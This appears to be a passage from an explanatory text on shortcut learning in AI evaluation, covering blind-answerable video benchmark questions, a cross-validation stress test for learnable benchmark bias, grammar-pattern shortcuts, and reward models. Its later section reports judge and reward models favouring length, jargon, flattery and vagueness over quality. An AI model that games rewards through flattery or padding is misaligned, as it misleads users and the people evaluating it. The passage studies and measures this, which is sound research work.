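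Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions that could be answered blind into four kinds. The most common kind in VideoMMMU and MMVU could be answered from outside knowledge. In the second kind, the wording reveals the answer, as when a question about a cookie that has been "decorated" offers the option "more colorful". In the third, the model can eliminate the wrong options because they are implausible, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor. In the fourth, the model assumes a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happens to be right.

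Elimination combines knowledge of the world with a dataset artifact. The knowledge is that people pour oil into a wok, and the artifact is that the other options were written so badly that they were implausible.

### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which a language model brings from its earlier training, from statistical shortcuts, which it can learn from patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers. A blind test can't separate the two, because a model may use both in the same answer. The researchers therefore measure how much a model's blind accuracy improves after it has learned from the benchmark itself.

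The method, which they call the Test-set Stress-Test, uses cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text of four parts, including the correct answers but no images or videos.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, again from text alone.
4. Repeat until every question has been in the part left out.

Each question $x$ thus gets a score $s(x)$ from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it reflects how close the answer is. If $s_0(x)$ is the score of the same model before this training, the benchmark's learnable bias is the average improvement over its $N$ questions:

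$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(s(x) - s_0(x)\big).$$

Subtracting $s_0(x)$ removes most of what the model had already learned. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and got the following results.

| Benchmark | Blind score before | Blind score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
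| MMStar (chosen to require the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the picture. Training on other MMMU questions taught Qwen2-7B almost nothing, so the blind answers must come mainly from knowledge rather than patterns in the questions. By contrast, software generated most of VSI-Bench's questions from templates, and they contain strong patterns. For example, the answer to counting questions is often "2". CV-Bench has similar patterns. In its questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that include one.

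Language model size also affects scores on the two benchmarks differently. Across three sizes of the same system, blind scores on MMMU rose with size, and using the larger language model raised scores more than providing the pictures did. Blind scores on VSI-Bench stayed flat. A larger model has more general knowledge to draw on, but that knowledge can't predict that the rooms chosen for VSI-Bench happen to contain two of most things.

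A model can learn to answer a benchmark's video questions without the video if it trains on questions made in the same way. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes, and trained a video model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Someone who saw only the scores with the video would think the model had become much better at judging space.

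More than 1.6 points of the gain may have come from watching the videos, because the model may have learned to judge some distances by watching that it could also have guessed. Brown and colleagues made a version of VSI-Bench without the most predictable questions. On that version, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it. So the model did learn something about the videos, but much of its improvement there didn't depend on them.

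The method also does not cleanly separate knowledge from regularities in the benchmark. For questions about the size of objects, a simpler version of the test relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model that learns their average size from the benchmark has learned a fact about dishwashers. The gain $\Delta$ therefore includes some real knowledge that Qwen2-7B lacked.

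Brown and colleagues mention other limits. A question may share its video with questions in the other parts, which makes it easier to predict, but keeping all the questions about a scene together lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of about 13 to 18 points. A small gain also doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The gain on MMMU was 5.4 points instead of −0.7 when measured by the share of questions for which the correct option came first.

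Artifacts in training data can make the trained model worse. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in a popular collection for training video models without seeing the video or image. When they removed these questions and trained a model on the rest, it scored up to 6.2 points higher than a model trained on the whole collection.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

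Language models can also pick up correlations from text alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) studied whether models link a subject area to a grammatical pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training data follow one pattern, a model could use that pattern as a sign that a question is about geography.

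They built artificial training data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, and used it to train OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tested the models on questions that kept the original pattern but changed the words, and on questions that kept the meaning but changed the pattern. The models often gave the original answer even when the new words made no sense. For example, a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?". The models also often got a factual question wrong when it asked for the same fact in a pattern from another subject area.

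The training data exaggerated the correlation, so these experiments show that models can learn it but not how often they do. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the effect in existing models, including GPT-4o, on part of a public collection of instructions. The usual tests would not detect it, because their questions tend to follow the same patterns as the training data.

### Models that learn what people prefer

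Developers also use predictive models to train other models. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers to the same question people prefer, then adjust a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people have tended to prefer longer or better formatted answers, the reward model can learn to reward length or formatting even when they don't improve the answer.

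*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) tested models that judge answers, using pairs in which one answer had more of a single trait (length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). The models chose the answer with more of the trait in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's about 40% of the time. On average, the five traits had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a strong reward model's preferences (0.36).

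Training the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was worse reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their overall score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed about the same, so it gave little indication of how much a model relied on these traits.

### What scale can change

There is good reason to expect larger models to rely less on some spurious features. In the regression example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the best weight on a spurious feature shrinks as the core feature becomes less noisy. A model that extracts core features more accurately may therefore rely less on spurious ones, such as an image's background, which would help explain why accuracy often improves on shifted data too.

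This works only if a better model can predict the label almost perfectly from the core feature. People disagree about which of two answers is better, so even a much larger reward model can't predict every preference from the quality of the answers, and using length will still lower its loss wherever length is correlated with what people chose. On a benchmark where half the answers are "2", a better model could in principle count the objects, but we can't tell from a high score whether it did.
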